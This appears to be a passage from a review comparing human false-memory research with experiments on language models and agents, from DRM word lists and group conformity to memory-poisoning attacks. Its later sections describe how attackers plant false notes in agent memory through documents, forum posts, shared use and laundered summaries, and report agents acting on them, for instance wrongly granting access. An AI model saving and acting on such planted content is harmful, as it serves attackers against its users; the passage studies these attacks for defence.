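Most studies that give human memory tests to language models test the context window. The researcher puts a list or story into a conversation and asks about it a few turns later, while the original text is still there. This is like letting a person keep the list during the test. *When Context Changes* (2026), which examines errors models make after a fact has been updated, calls this access to the original text a critical difference from human memory, although a model can still fail to use text in its window. Tests of stored memory, in which the original text is gone and the model has only its notes, are rarer and more informative about agents.

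### Lists of related words

In the DRM task, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later often remember the word "sleep", which was not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word a lure.

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 12 such lists in one message, then asked about one word at a time over another 168 messages. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the instructions. The table shows how often each model wrongly said a word had been on a list. For comparison, people accept about 70% of the lures from these lists.

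| Model | Lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted other words just as often, so the theme of the lists did not cause its errors. Only Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B clearly showed the effect seen in people, and it was much weaker in these models.

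*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) also tested the context window. GPT-4.1 studied 120 words from eight lists and recognised all of them, even after solving some arithmetic problems. It also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words. Two smaller open models accepted no lures. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's errors as consistent with the human effect, but there were only eight lures, one per list, so 11.4% is about one lure per test.

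Both studies used published lists, which the models may have seen in training. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) reports that in pilot runs Claude Opus 5.5 could name the missing words of the classic lists. A model may reject "sleep" because it recognises the test, so a low error rate on these lists is weak evidence of an accurate memory.

### Right details in the wrong place

Models make more errors when they have to remember which items went together. In another of Cao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 studied pairs of made-up objects and locations. Half of the test pairs were ones it had studied, and half recombined an object and a location from different pairs. The model accepted 17% of the recombined pairs when each object and location had appeared in only one studied pair, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. It recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs in both cases.

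People show a similar pattern. In a 1983 study that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairs per item rose from one to four. Smołka and Rubínová's participants had a related problem remembering which of four similar missions a building belonged to.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) analysed about 15,000 errors that 54 models made when older and newer items in the context window competed. Fewer than 1% of the errors were values that had never appeared. Most were values from the wrong position in the sequence.

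These mistakes may have different causes from a witness's source errors, though they look similar. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models recall strings of digits, and found that the two often make different kinds of mistakes even when they fail on the same string.

### Did the model write the word or read it?

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what a person perceived from what they imagined. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is distinguishing text the user supplied from text the model generated. An agent that confuses the two could save its own guess as something the user said.

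In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this in six open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In each trial, a model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up. It then said whether the word had come from outside or from itself.

When the question came straight after the word, all six models correctly identified every word they had generated. Their results on supplied words varied. In the version that spread each trial over several turns, Llama 3.3 70B identified all the supplied words, while Gemma 3 12B identified only 48%.

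Much of this failure began before the models judged any sources. They sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the one supplied, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63% of trials when the whole task came in a single turn. After such an error, the model had in fact made up the word in its answer, so the question about the word's source no longer had a clear answer. When models copied the word correctly, their estimated accuracy was at least 91%, excluding one model whose estimate was unreliable.

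Reading errors don't explain all the mistakes, even in the immediate test. In the multi-turn version, Gemma 3 12B copied far more words correctly but identified the source of only 54% of them.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Overall accuracy was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on supplied words was 79% after correct copying and 68% after a reading error, so reading errors cannot explain most of the failure in the delayed test.

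People also tend to mistake imagined words for ones they saw. Ranjan and colleagues relate the models' results to Johnson and colleagues' framework, in which perceived items leave more sensory and contextual detail than imagined ones. A preference for answering "external" seems a more likely explanation. One version of Gemma 3 27B gave that answer for all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback. Most models were near chance on a measure that separates the ability to tell the sources apart from such a preference, though Llama 3.3 70B did much better.

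Telling the models whether each answer was right did not change their average accuracy, though accuracy became about 57% for both kinds of word. Feedback also increased reading errors and led Gemma 3 12B to reverse its answers systematically. Confidence in the delayed test did not predict accuracy.

Both experiments test the context window, where the conversation records who supplied each word. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the window's length at the software's default setting, so the longest conversations may have lost their earliest turns, which would explain some of the failures.

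### Ten nights of rewritten notes

Zou's experiment tests stored memory to examine a theory about dreams by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Hoel proposed that dreams replay the day in distorted form, which keeps the brain from fitting recent events too closely. If a similar process works in agents, corrupting the record that an agent learns from should reduce its recall only slightly and help it with new tasks.

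The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, whose trained weights stayed fixed. It went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Every night it read the day's transcript and edited a list of notes, and the next morning it had only the notes. The notes had a size limit, which grew from 19,500 to 117,000 tokens, so the agent couldn't store everything.

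Zou altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the turns in the transcript before each nightly rewrite. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. In one set of conditions, Zou added plausible wrong details to the selected turns or replaced them with a turn from an earlier day. In the other set, Zou replaced or interrupted them with passages or stray words from *Moby-Dick*. Every condition used the same three conversation histories, each with 84 answerable questions. The table shows the average share of questions the agent answered correctly after the tenth night.

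| Turns altered | Plausible wrong details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

An agent that kept only the most recent turns, without rewriting them, scored 14%. The drop to 60% is much larger than the variation between histories, but the smaller drops at 20% are not. Random text had no consistent effect.

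At the 40% level, random text altered 40% of the turns that contained an answer and wrong details altered 37%, so missing the answers does not explain why random text did less harm. The agent seems to have recognised the random text and left it out of its notes. In one random-text run that Zou inspected, the notes contained 112 remarks about corrupted content and nothing from *Moby-Dick*, although the agent's instructions never mentioned corruption. In a run with wrong details, the notes contained one such remark.

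Many answers appeared in more than one turn, so Zou picked out the questions for which some of those turns had been altered and at least one remained intact. When the altered turns contained random text, the agent answered 79% of 57 such questions correctly, about the same as the 75% it answered correctly with an unaltered transcript. When they contained wrong details, it answered only 40% of 67 correctly and often stored the false version, even though the true answer was still in the transcript.

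An agent that chose at random between a true and a false version would get about half of 75%, or 38%. The observed 40% is close to that, so the agent may have had little basis for choosing. This calculation is rough, because some answers appeared more than twice and an alteration could miss the detail that mattered. The agent's instructions for the nightly rewrite were to keep the newer version when something had changed. This may also have contributed, because a false detail in a later turn would look like a change.

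Zou compares the result to the misinformation effect, but the likeness is limited. Loftus's participants saw an event and then were given a false detail by another source. Zou's agent had only the transcript, which had been edited so that the false details appeared as the user's or the assistant's own words. A source test could not have helped the agent, because the true and false details appeared to come from the same sources.

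Small amounts of false content could still be harmful, even though the score was unchanged at 5%. An attacker may need only one false note, and an average over 84 questions can hide its effect.

The agent also took a DRM test on the eleventh day, with new lists that it could not have seen in training. It accepted no lures that evening or after another nightly rewrite, whereas GPT-4.1 had accepted 11.4% in Cao and colleagues' study. The two figures come from different models and different lists, so they don't show that stored notes are safer than a context window. According to Zou, the agent accepted no lures because it can't read back a word it never wrote down. That holds as long as the notes contain the actual words. The size limit didn't delete a whole note in any run, and the agent could still recall at least 93% of an ordered list in every run that Zou could score. If the agent had room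 only for "a list of words about sleep", it might accept a lure, as people do.

Corruption did not help with new tasks either. The agent applied 53% of the facts it had learned about a user to a different kind of task when the transcript was unaltered, and 36% to 44% when it was corrupted, but the results varied too much between histories to show that corruption did harm. The experiment also used only one model, and a model that failed to recognise random text might store it too.

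### Groups that talk a model out of the right answer

Many people remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. Shared false memories like this are called the Mandela effect, and two studies from 2026 looked for something similar in groups of agents.

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer 4,838 multiple-choice questions on their own. Each model then joined a discussion in which other agents supported a wrong answer. In some groups these agents had no assigned roles, while in others they played scripted parts, such as an expert who endorses the wrong answer and a doubter who comes to accept it.

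In some tests, the model answered in the same conversation, which tests the context window. In others, it answered in a new conversation that included a summary of the discussion's conclusions, a simple form of stored memory. The table covers the questions that a model had answered correctly alone and shows how many of them it then got wrong.

| Model | Plain group, same conversation | Plain group, from a summary | Scripted group, same conversation |
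|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

The summary of a plain group's discussion did less harm than the discussion itself in 12 of the 13 models, probably because the summary left out much of the argument and the model no longer had the group's messages in its context. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to memory decay, but a written summary doesn't decay. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, perhaps because it accepted a conclusion stated without the supporting argument.

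The figures for summaries of scripted discussions are unreliable. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong when it answered alone, and reportedly changed only 1.7% of its right answers to wrong ones after reading the summary. Its error rate after reading should therefore be no higher than about 19%, but Xu and colleagues report 39.3%.

Larger plain groups misled models more, up to about seven agents. Each extra agent also repeated the wrong answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more sources from the effect of repetition. O'Donnell and colleagues did separate the two in human witnesses. Scripted groups misled models most with six agents. With nine or more, models made fewer errors than when they answered alone, which Xu and colleagues attribute to suspicion of such a coordinated group.

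Two kinds of instruction reduced the effect. Telling GPT-4o to start from its own knowledge and justify any change of mind cut the share of right answers lost to a scripted group's influence from 56% to 17%. Telling it to examine the other agents' roles and persuasive tactics cut the share to 25%.

Xu and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting false claims. Before the retraining, the model abandoned 99.5% of its right answers when a scripted group contradicted them. Afterward, it abandoned 18.2%. But the retrained model also abandoned 38.5% of its right answers when the group supported them, which resembles the tainted truth effect in people. Adding examples of accepting good advice to the training reduced the share abandoned despite the group's support to 1.1%, and the share abandoned when the group was misleading rose only slightly, to 21.5%.

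These questions mostly tested what the models had learned in training, not their memory of an event. The closest human case is a witness who remembers the stop sign but defers to someone else. Models can rely on existing knowledge for such questions, but an agent deciding where a café owner buys coffee cannot, because its training does not contain the answer.

### Claims that outlast the agent that invented them

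Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both the context window and stored notes in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They invented 540 claims, including one that a pop group had added a nonexistent member. In each group of six agents, one promoted the claim and the other five were not told to favour it.

The groups ran for ten rounds. In each round, an agent read its neighbours' messages, its own notes and the top three results from a simulated web. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and rewrote its notes. Agents that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in later searches.

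Without any of this material, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims. After ten rounds, the average share of the five agents that accepted a claim was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Accepting a claim about a new product or band member after reading several articles about it is not unreasonable, since nothing in the simulated web contradicted it. However, the Qwen models also accepted 82% of the impossible claims, such as those that broke a physical law or a mathematical definition.

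The promoter usually ran on the same model as the agents it was trying to persuade. When the promoter was the much smaller Qwen3-8B, Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate was 10% on a sample of 100 claims, compared with 47% in the main experiment with the same network layout. The quality of the false articles therefore probably matters.

The false claims also affected later answers. Yu and colleagues asked the agents for three recommendations, such as which members of the pop group to follow. When the agents relied on what they had already read, the invented item appeared in 15% of answers from Claude Opus 5 and 76% of those from Qwen3-32B.

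To test whether claims would persist without the agent promoting them, Yu and colleagues removed that agent at round five in groups running on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. By round ten, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. They suggest that the remaining articles and the agents' notes both sustained the claims.

Yu and colleagues' other results suggest that agents accepted claims mainly because of the articles. Qwen3-8B agents with only web search accepted 85% of claims, and those with only messages accepted 27.5%. Adding notes raised these figures by just one to two percentage points. Agents with only notes accepted 6.6%, but this is weak evidence about memory because they had never received false evidence to write down. A proper test would remove the articles and messages after agents had accepted a claim and leave the notes, but Yu and colleagues did not run one.

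Four remedies were tested on Qwen3-8B, which had an acceptance rate of 84.4% without them. A reminder to think independently and assess information from other sources reduced the rate to 79.7%. Labelling the original web pages as official reduced it only to 83.4%, but this is a weak test of source labels because those pages never mentioned the invented items, so agents had no contrary evidence to trust.

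Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better. After the promoter left, adding an article that disputed the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and sending every agent a notice that the claim was false reduced it to 27.8%. Agents saw the article only if it was among the top three search results, but the notice appeared directly in their messages.

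## Experiments that plant false content in agent memory

Unlike Yu and colleagues' experiment, experiments on memory poisoning usually end the session in which the agent receives the false content and start a new one, so the content can reach the new session only through memory.

### Early attacks and the effect of true memories

AgentPoison (Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts malicious records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base, which requires access that few outsiders have. MINJA (Shen Dong and colleagues, 2025) requires only ordinary use of an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker sends queries that lead the agent to store a harmful record itself. Dong and colleagues reported that the injection succeeded more than 95% of the time, and that the attack worked more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

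Those figures came from idealised conditions, with little else in the agent's memory. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attack was meant to make the agent return another patient's data when someone asked about a particular patient. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers gave the agent six true records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and 0% on Llama.

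The agent retrieved the three records whose wording was closest to the question, so true records about the patient could displace the poisoned ones. Sending four poisoned queries instead of two made no significant difference. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised the success rate to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

By then the store held about ten records, so the agent was retrieving nearly everything. The poisoned content reached GPT-4o-mini every time, but the attack worked less often than with an empty memory. True records therefore seem to help both by competing for retrieval and by giving the model correct examples to follow.

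The re-test used one pair of patients, one question and two small models. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That may be true for patients staff often ask about, but a newly admitted patient would have no true records to compete with the false one.

### Getting a false note written

In most later experiments, the attacker controls only something the agent reads. Pulipaka and colleagues combined news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with 700 false memories, and asked assistants ordinary questions about the documents. 500 of the memories were about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were meant to change how an agent used its tools.

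The researchers compared a simple attack from earlier work with one they had optimised automatically on other models. The table shows how often each assistant saved the false memory when its own model controlled the memory tool.

| Model | Simple attack, preferences and beliefs | Optimised attack, preferences and beliefs | Optimised attack, agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 91.5% |
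| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 6.5% |

GPT-5.5 saved 4.2% of the false memories under one attack and 99.8% under the other, so a model's resistance to a known attack is little assurance that it will resist a better one. The 99.8% rate reflects what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often a misleading document ends up in memory.

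The software around the model also affected how often it saved false memories. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini. Its rates under the optimised attack fell to 75% for preferences and beliefs and 46.5% for agent actions when the false content also had to get past a separate memory manager that decided what to keep.

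Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times, so the attack works on real products. The rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory.

When a model didn't save the false memory, it usually just answered the question without mentioning the attack. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which openly refused in 42% of such cases involving preferences and beliefs and 61% of those involving agent actions. Users of the other models would seldom learn that the document was hostile.

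Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases in a benchmark called MPBench. On average, the agents wrote the planted content to memory in 50.46% of cases, which the researchers call the attack success rate. The rate was much lower for OpenClaw (34%) than for HERMES (67%).

The difference was largest for false facts that contained no instruction. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and HERMES saved 65%. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES's looser policy on what to save.

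Both agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the results may not hold for other models. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers put the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted external data, a label an agent would not always have in practice.

Some memory systems store planted content whether or not a model accepts it as true. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues gave five memory systems a record of each finished session, including everything the agent's tools had returned. Four of the systems kept some form of the planted text in at least 98% of runs, even with an unoptimised attack. Mem0, which stores only extracted facts, kept it in 61%. A rate near 100% may therefore mean only that a system stores most of what it receives.

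### Retrieving it for a later task

Pulipaka and colleagues next put false memories into a store with harmless ones and gave the assistants new requests, half of them related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. It picked the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it picked false memories about preferences or beliefs 3% to 8% of the time, and false memories about an agent's actions 13% to 19% of the time.

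Similarity search was less selective, because it always returned a fixed number of notes, however poor the match. When it returned the 15 closest of 40 to 60 notes, it included false preferences and beliefs for 34% to 44% of unrelated requests. Returning only five notes cut this to 3% to 6%. That didn't help with false memories about agent actions, which the search returned for at least 98% of unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues think this is because such memories resemble the requests people make of agents.

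Yang and colleagues tracked planted content through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows their results for an unoptimised attack on an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, where all the tasks in a sequence were of the same type.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
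| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |

A-MEM and Graphiti stored the planted text about equally often, but A-MEM retrieved it nearly three times as often. A-MEM searches whole session notes, whereas Graphiti returns only short facts. Mem0's retrieval figure includes runs in which it had stored nothing, so Mem0 usually retrieved the planted text once it was stored.

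Other memories also reduced retrieval in a further experiment, in which Yang and colleagues first filled the store with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and then used a mix of the four types of task. All five systems retrieved the planted content less often than on mixed tasks without that history. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and its agent never acted on what it retrieved.

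In four of the five systems, the agent also acted on the planted content less often as more sessions passed, which is consistent with competition from newer notes. In Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% in the mixed tasks without the history, probably because Letta keeps some core notes permanently in the context window.

### From a stored note to an action

Once the false memory was in the context window, Pulipaka and colleagues' agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in 6% to 17% of unrelated tasks. Across all 1,200 agent runs, they acted on it in 45.5%.

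Relevance probably matters because an agent has no obvious reason to use a false memory unrelated to its task. A related one can look like the user's preference or a workplace rule that the agent should follow, and the agent can follow it while still seeming to do what the user asked.

Yang and colleagues' agents acted on the planted content much less often, in at most about a quarter of the tasks for which the system retrieved it. But that figure covers every later task, including many that gave the agent little opportunity to do what the attacker wanted. It also depended on the attack. With Letta, an optimised attack raised the share of retrievals that led to action from 24% to 64%, while the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%.

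Optimised attacks could also do more damage in later tasks than in the session where the planted text first appeared. A-MEM's agent carried out the attacker's aim in 19% of those first sessions but in 44% of later tasks, so checking only the first session would have underestimated the danger.

Planted content also multiplied, as when the café's order from Northgate produced a second note. Newer copies appeared in about 40% of A-MEM's retrievals of planted content with the simple attack and about 63% with the optimised one. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes can make an instruction look like established practice. Repetition has a similar effect on human witnesses, but here the copies could be a result of the agents' actions rather than a cause, because agents that act more often also create more copies.

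All this means that a high writing rate need not lead to a high rate of harm. For a related conversation with GPT-5.5, Pulipaka and colleagues' rates for writing, retrieval and use multiply to roughly:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

So the false memory was saved almost 100% of the time but had the intended effect in about half of related conversations. In unrelated ones, GPT-5.5 never used it. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues calculated overall success rates of 41% to 74% for related conversations and 3% to 66% for related agent tasks. The 3% was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it rarely saved that kind of memory. For unrelated agent tasks, the rate was at most 5% when a model chose the memories, but reached 27.5% with similarity search.

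The same calculation makes MPBench's two agents look even less alike. Dash and colleagues found that content written to memory influenced a later answer or action 41% of the time on average (17% for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES). Multiplying the writing and influence rates for each type of attack, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The headline figure of 50.46% is therefore far too high as an estimate of how often attacks on OpenClaw succeeded.

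Even a low success rate per task can be a concern, because a stored note can affect many tasks. After the long harmless history, Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs. The harm also depends on the action. Sending one confidential file to a stranger may do more harm than recommending the wrong drink a hundred times.

### False posts that contain no commands

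Many of these attacks include an instruction that the agent might recognise as suspicious. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested ordinary misinformation instead. They used OpenClaw, an agent that regularly checks email, news feeds and other sources in the background. In the version they tested, these checks shared a session with the user's conversation, so whatever the agent read entered the same context window. By default, the user saw nothing unless the agent raised an alert.

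The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and filled it with posts and comments. A post might recommend a software version with a known security flaw, a fictional financial service with a hidden weakness, or an academic paper that didn't exist, with three cases of each kind. The posts didn't tell the agent to save anything or ignore its user. Five agents read them, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities in their settings.

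In the first experiment, each agent read a post in the background and then answered a related question from its user in the same session, so this tested the context window, not stored memory. The researchers varied whether the post's author was a forum moderator or an ordinary member, and whether all the comments agreed or at least one expressed doubt.

Posts misled agents most when a moderator wrote them and every comment agreed. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status. An ordinary member's post still misled many agents if the comments supported it, and a moderator's post lost much of its influence if a commenter expressed doubt.

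This seems to conflict with O'Donnell and colleagues' finding that the number of witnesses made little difference to people, but the two experiments varied different things. In the agent experiment, comments that all agreed also repeated the claim, and the alternative included an explicit reason for caution. The agents may have been responding to the number of supporters, the repetition or the absence of a warning.

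Personality made a large difference. The table shows how often each agent gave the misleading answer after reading a moderator's post with unanimous support.

| Personality | No web search | Web search available |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61% | 61% |
| Cheerful | 58% | 53% |
| Curious | 50% | 50% |
| Wise | 50% | 47% |
| Sceptical | 17% | 11% |

These percentages are consistent with 36 runs each, which would mean that without web search the sceptical agent gave the misleading answer about six times and the bold one about 22 times. The sceptical agent's settings told it to ask for sources and not to treat popular agreement as proof, and popular agreement was the evidence the posts offered. The researchers did not measure whether it also rejected good advice, as people sometimes reject true details after a warning.

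Web search barely helped, reducing the average from 47% to 44%. The agents could choose whether to search, and some trusted the post even after searching.

The second experiment tested stored memory. After an agent had read a post and done some unrelated tasks, its user asked it to save what it had learned, without mentioning the post. The request ranged from a casual hint to an instruction to review the whole session and save useful findings. The researchers then asked the related question in a new session.

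In these runs, the background task sent the agent straight to the false post. In a third experiment, the agent browsed a forum where only one post in twenty was false, while OpenClaw trimmed older material from the context window as usual. Both experiments used posts that were written by people in authority and had unanimous support.

| Request to save | Saved, direct reading | Misled later | Misled later, with web search | Saved, one post in twenty | Misled later | Misled later, with web search |
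|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 11% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| Instruction to review the session | 91% | 76% | 42% | 29% | 18% | 11% |

The first row works as a control. When the user didn't ask the agent to save anything, it kept none of the false claims and never gave the misleading answers later. The posts therefore affected later answers only if the user asked the agent to save the day's work, an ordinary request that the user would have had no reason to think was risky.

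Each percentage appears to represent 45 runs, so small differences could be due to chance. The drop from 18% to 13% in the forum experiment, for example, is only two runs. The gap between 91% and 29% is much too large to be due to chance. Mixing the false post with 19 harmless ones clearly protected the agents, though not completely.

When the agents saved a false claim, it usually affected the answer. With direct reading and the strongest request, about 41 runs saved the claim and 34 gave the misleading answer. That share is much higher than in *MemoryDojo*, probably because the later question was about exactly the choice the post had recommended.

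Web search helped more in a new session than in the original one. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but the agent may have found a short note easier to question than a full discussion in which everyone agreed. The rate of misleading answers fell most for the fictional financial services, from 73% to 20%. Searches for these would have found no real information, which may have made the agents cautious. For the real software, which had public security warnings, the agents still gave the misleading answer in 60% of runs.

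The exact rates may not apply to other agents because all the agents tested ran on one small model and a version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A later update included a proposal to remove uneventful background checks from the session record, but background reading could still enter the user's session. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged whether the answers were misleading, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand.

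Zhang and colleagues compare their results with the misinformation effect and with failures of source monitoring in people. The experiments don't establish that the causes are the same. Nobody asked the agents where they had learned a claim, so an agent might have known that the claim came from a forum and trusted it anyway. The agents also had no earlier memory of the fictional services that the posts could distort.

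### Misleading an agent with true records

An agent's memory can mislead it even when every record is accurate. In an invented example, the café owner's agent has ten records of deliveries from Northgate, which arrived on time except before public holidays. If the agent keeps only the records from ordinary weeks, it may conclude that Northgate is always reliable and order from it just before a holiday.

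In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of manipulation on six models. They took a set of genuine experiences and changed either which ones the agent kept or the order in which it turned them into a lasting policy. They counted only questions that the agent had answered properly both with no memory and with a normal one. On multiple-choice questions, changing which experiences the agent kept produced the unwanted answer in 52% to 84% of cases, and changing the order did so in 37% to 95%.

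Most of the first effect came from the missing records. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the proper answer to 48% of the questions after learning from the selected experiences and to 94% after learning from all of them. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 29% and 96%.

Changing the order of experiences could cause errors even without an attacker. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the experiences at random, Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly 84% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 78%, although both had answered all of these questions correctly with the normal order. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation between runs. Orders designed to mislead lowered the figures further, to 62% and 42%.

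The researchers controlled the selection and order of the records, whereas a real attacker would have to find a way to influence both. The results therefore show how sensitive these agents are to selection and order, but not how often such an attack would succeed. Checking each record for accuracy would not prevent the attack, because none of the records is false.

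## Experiments on how stored summaries lose source and doubt

An agent's memory can also go wrong when a system writes it down, as when consolidation dropped the mention of the catalogue from the café owner's note. This is an example of laundering, in which a claim passes through a summary or a trusted tool and loses its source or its doubt, or comes to seem better sourced or more certain than it was.

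### From a casual remark to a decision

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, used an invented access-control agent to follow a false claim through this process. The agent compares a person's clearance (viewer, editor, admin or owner, from lowest to highest) with the clearance a resource requires. It can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine the person's clearance.

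Alice, a fictional colleague, has only viewer access. Someone complains about a broken coffee machine and mentions in passing that Alice "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem, another product that uses a language model to extract facts, stored that she "was promoted to admin last week". Both records omit who made the claim and that it was an aside. In a later session, the agent receives the record along with Alice's request for something restricted to editors and above. The agent grants the request because admin outranks editor.

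Kwon planted a similar remark ten times and followed each one with five requests. With Mem0's records, each of the five models wrongly granted 72% of the requests. That figure depends on the mix of requests, because the models granted every request that an admin was allowed to make and refused only those that required an owner.

Both products turned the remark into a flat fact every time, as they did with four other wordings. A store that kept each message word for word never did, but this follows from the scoring. Kwon counted a record as laundered if it stated the clearance without any sign of who had said so, and the word-for-word store labels every message with its speaker. Keeping the original words gave little protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no wrongful grants with that store, but the other four models still granted 72%.

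Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but none of the five wordings contains a word such as "probably", so they show the loss of the speaker and the casual setting but not the loss of stated doubt. Two other tests are better evidence about doubt. Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a network of linked records, never stored "probably an admin" as a plain fact in 12 attempts, but it stored rumours as plain facts in 11 of 12. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 ten hedged or second-hand claims. Mem0 stored eight of them, and a program that looks for missing doubt and attribution flagged five. The program also wrongly flagged one of five confident claims used for comparison. One of the hedged or second-hand claims read "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". Mem0 recorded a promotion in late July or early August, a date that was not in the message.

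### Named sources and stated doubt

Laundering can remove both a claim's source and the doubt about it. To find out which loss matters more, Kwon bypassed the memory products and gave the agent seven versions of the false claim. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted access, out of 72 requests.

| Wording of the claim that Alice is an admin | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
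|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mix of requests again limits the grant rate to 81%, which means that a model at that rate treated Alice as an admin throughout. Naming a user as the source clearly reduced grants only for Haiku, while wording that expressed doubt reduced them for every model.

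Kwon concludes that agents respond to confidence and not to source. The evidence that they ignore source is weaker, because neither named source gave the agent much reason for doubt, unlike Pravda, which Yale students distrusted in the early research on the sleeper effect. A system of record is normally worth believing, and the agent could not tell that the reference to it was forged.

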